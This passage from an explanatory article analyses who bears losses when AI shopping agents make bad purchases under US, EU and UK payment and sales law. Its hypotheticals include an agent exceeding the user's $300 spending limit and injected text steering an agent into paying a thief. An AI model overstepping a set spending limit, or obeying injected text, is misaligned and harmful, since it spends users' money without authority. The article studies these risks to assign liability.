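The model law has a similar test for unexpected actions. Suppose a shop's agent offers a $279 machine for $2.79. The buyer cannot rely on the offer if the shop could not reasonably have expected its agent to make it, and the buyer knew or should have known this. The test is harder to apply when only the buyer's agent saw the price, because someone must then decide what the buyer "knew" through software.

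In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades in which programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court asked what the programmer of the winning side's software had known, because the software only followed his instructions, and it let the trades stand. A language model has no programmer who decided beforehand how it should respond to a pricing error, such as an espresso machine listed at $2.79. Its written reasoning might show that it noticed the error, but it is unsettled whether its owner should be treated as having noticed too.

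### Three bad purchases

Payment law offers a separate route to a refund, which usually depends on whether the user authorised the payment. The rules predate shopping agents, so the results below come from applying general rules and are not settled law.

**The agent exceeds its limit.** Suppose a user allows an agent to spend up to $300, and it spends $340 on an espresso machine, which the user receives. American law caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap probably doesn't apply here. Use is "unauthorised" only if it is by another person who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. The agent is not a person, the user gave it the card, and the user benefited by getting the machine.

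The official commentary on the debit-card rules supports the same conclusion. A consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The commentary's examples are relatives and co-workers, so applying the rule to software would be a further step. A user who set the $300 limit with the bank would have a much better claim than one who typed it into a chat.

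In the European Union, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. If a spending limit is part of that consent, a $340 payment that exceeds it looks unauthorised, and the provider must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. Showing that somebody used the card is not enough to prove consent. But if the agent filled in the wrong figure and the user then approved $340 on the bank's screen, the provider can argue that the consent was valid. The payer also generally bears no loss from an unauthorised payment if the provider did not require strong authentication, such as a fingerprint and a registered phone, which gives banks a reason to keep asking for approval.

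**The agent stays within its limit but buys the wrong thing.** It spends $280 on a machine too wide for the user's counter. The payment was authorised, so the rules on unauthorised payments do not apply in either place. American credit-card law lets users dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed, but this shop sent what the agent ordered. Debit-card law has no equivalent rule, although the card networks' rules may allow a chargeback when the seller is at fault.

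European sales law lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether they or their agent made the mistake. They usually pay the return postage. The right does not cover a hotel room booked for a fixed date or a product engraved with the user's name, so an agent's mistake on those can cost the full price.

**A third party deceives the agent.** If a seller falsely lists a cheaper machine as sold out, the user may have a claim against the seller for misrepresentation. The seller could argue that it never deceived the user, because the user did not read the listing. A court could answer that the user relied on the listing through the agent, much as a shop relies on an order sent by software. The user would need a record of what the agent read to prove that reliance.

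The payment rules are least clear when injected text makes an agent send $280 to a thief. If the agent is only the user's tool, one could argue that the user made the payment and must bear the loss, as people in the United States often do when a fraudster persuades them to transfer money. One could equally argue that the thief took control of the tool and started the payment without authority. Because the user got no benefit, the payment would then be an unauthorised transfer, which the bank must largely refund. The Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool does not decide between these arguments, and the judges expressly limited it to access under the CFAA.

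Britain does more than most countries to protect people who are tricked into making payments. Since October 2024, its banks have had to refund most victims of fraudulent domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The scheme does not cover card payments, which most shopping agents use. It was also written for people who were deceived themselves, so a bank could dispute whether it covers a customer whose software was manipulated into paying a fraudster.

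### Who should pay

Users have few clear claims against the AI company. They can sue for breach of contract or negligence, but the company's terms may limit what it owes. A new EU directive treats software as a product subject to strict liability, which means users don't have to prove negligence. The directive covers products sold after December 9, 2026. It compensates for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, so it would not help someone whose only loss is the price of a bad espresso machine.

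Each of the four parties could prevent some losses and has a reasonable objection to paying for the others.

| Who would pay | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| User | Chooses the agent, writes the instructions and gets the benefit | Cannot inspect the model or see what it read |
| AI company | Controls the model, its safeguards and the approval screen, and keeps the logs | May pay for vague instructions or for regretted purchases |
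| Merchant | Writes the listing, sets the return terms and can check the cart | Does not know what the user asked for |
| Banks and card networks | Can detect fraud across many purchases and refund quickly | See the amount and the payee, but often not the product |

A common approach in the economics of law is to place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A precaution is worth taking if:

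*cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of a loss × size of the loss*

Suppose false listings deceive an agent in one purchase out of 1,000 and cost the user $90 each time, an average of 9 cents per purchase. If the AI company can run a check that costs 1 cent per purchase and stops 60% of these losses, the check saves 5.4 cents and is worth running. If the user instead spends 30 seconds inspecting each purchase, and values that time at $18 an hour, the inspection costs 15 cents, more than the 9 cents it could save by catching every false listing. Making the user pay for the losses would then do little to prevent them, while making the AI company pay would give it a reason to run the check.

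The figures are invented, but the comparison often gives this result for injected text and false claims, which users rarely see. The result is different when the user forgets to mention a narrow counter, because a few words would have prevented the loss. An AI company that had to pay for such losses might make its agent ask about everything. It makes sense for a merchant to pay when its listing was false or it ignored a limit in a mandate it had agreed to check. But a dishonest seller may have disappeared by the time the user complains, so there is good reason for the bank or card network to refund the user first and recover the money later.

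Full refunds give users less reason to set limits on their agents, and some users will blame the agent for purchases they regret. Card companies already have this problem with customers who deny purchases they made. Making users bear a small fixed amount of the loss, like the $50 in American credit-card law, would discourage some of this without leaving anyone with a ruinous bill. It would work poorly for very small purchases, where the fixed amount could exceed the price.

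Making AI companies bear the loss also requires a company that can pay. When someone runs a free, open model on a home computer, there may be no provider with control over the purchase, and the volunteers who wrote the surrounding software could not insure strangers' shopping. Merchants could refuse orders from such agents or require the user's approval at checkout, so the choice of who pays would also affect which agents people can use.
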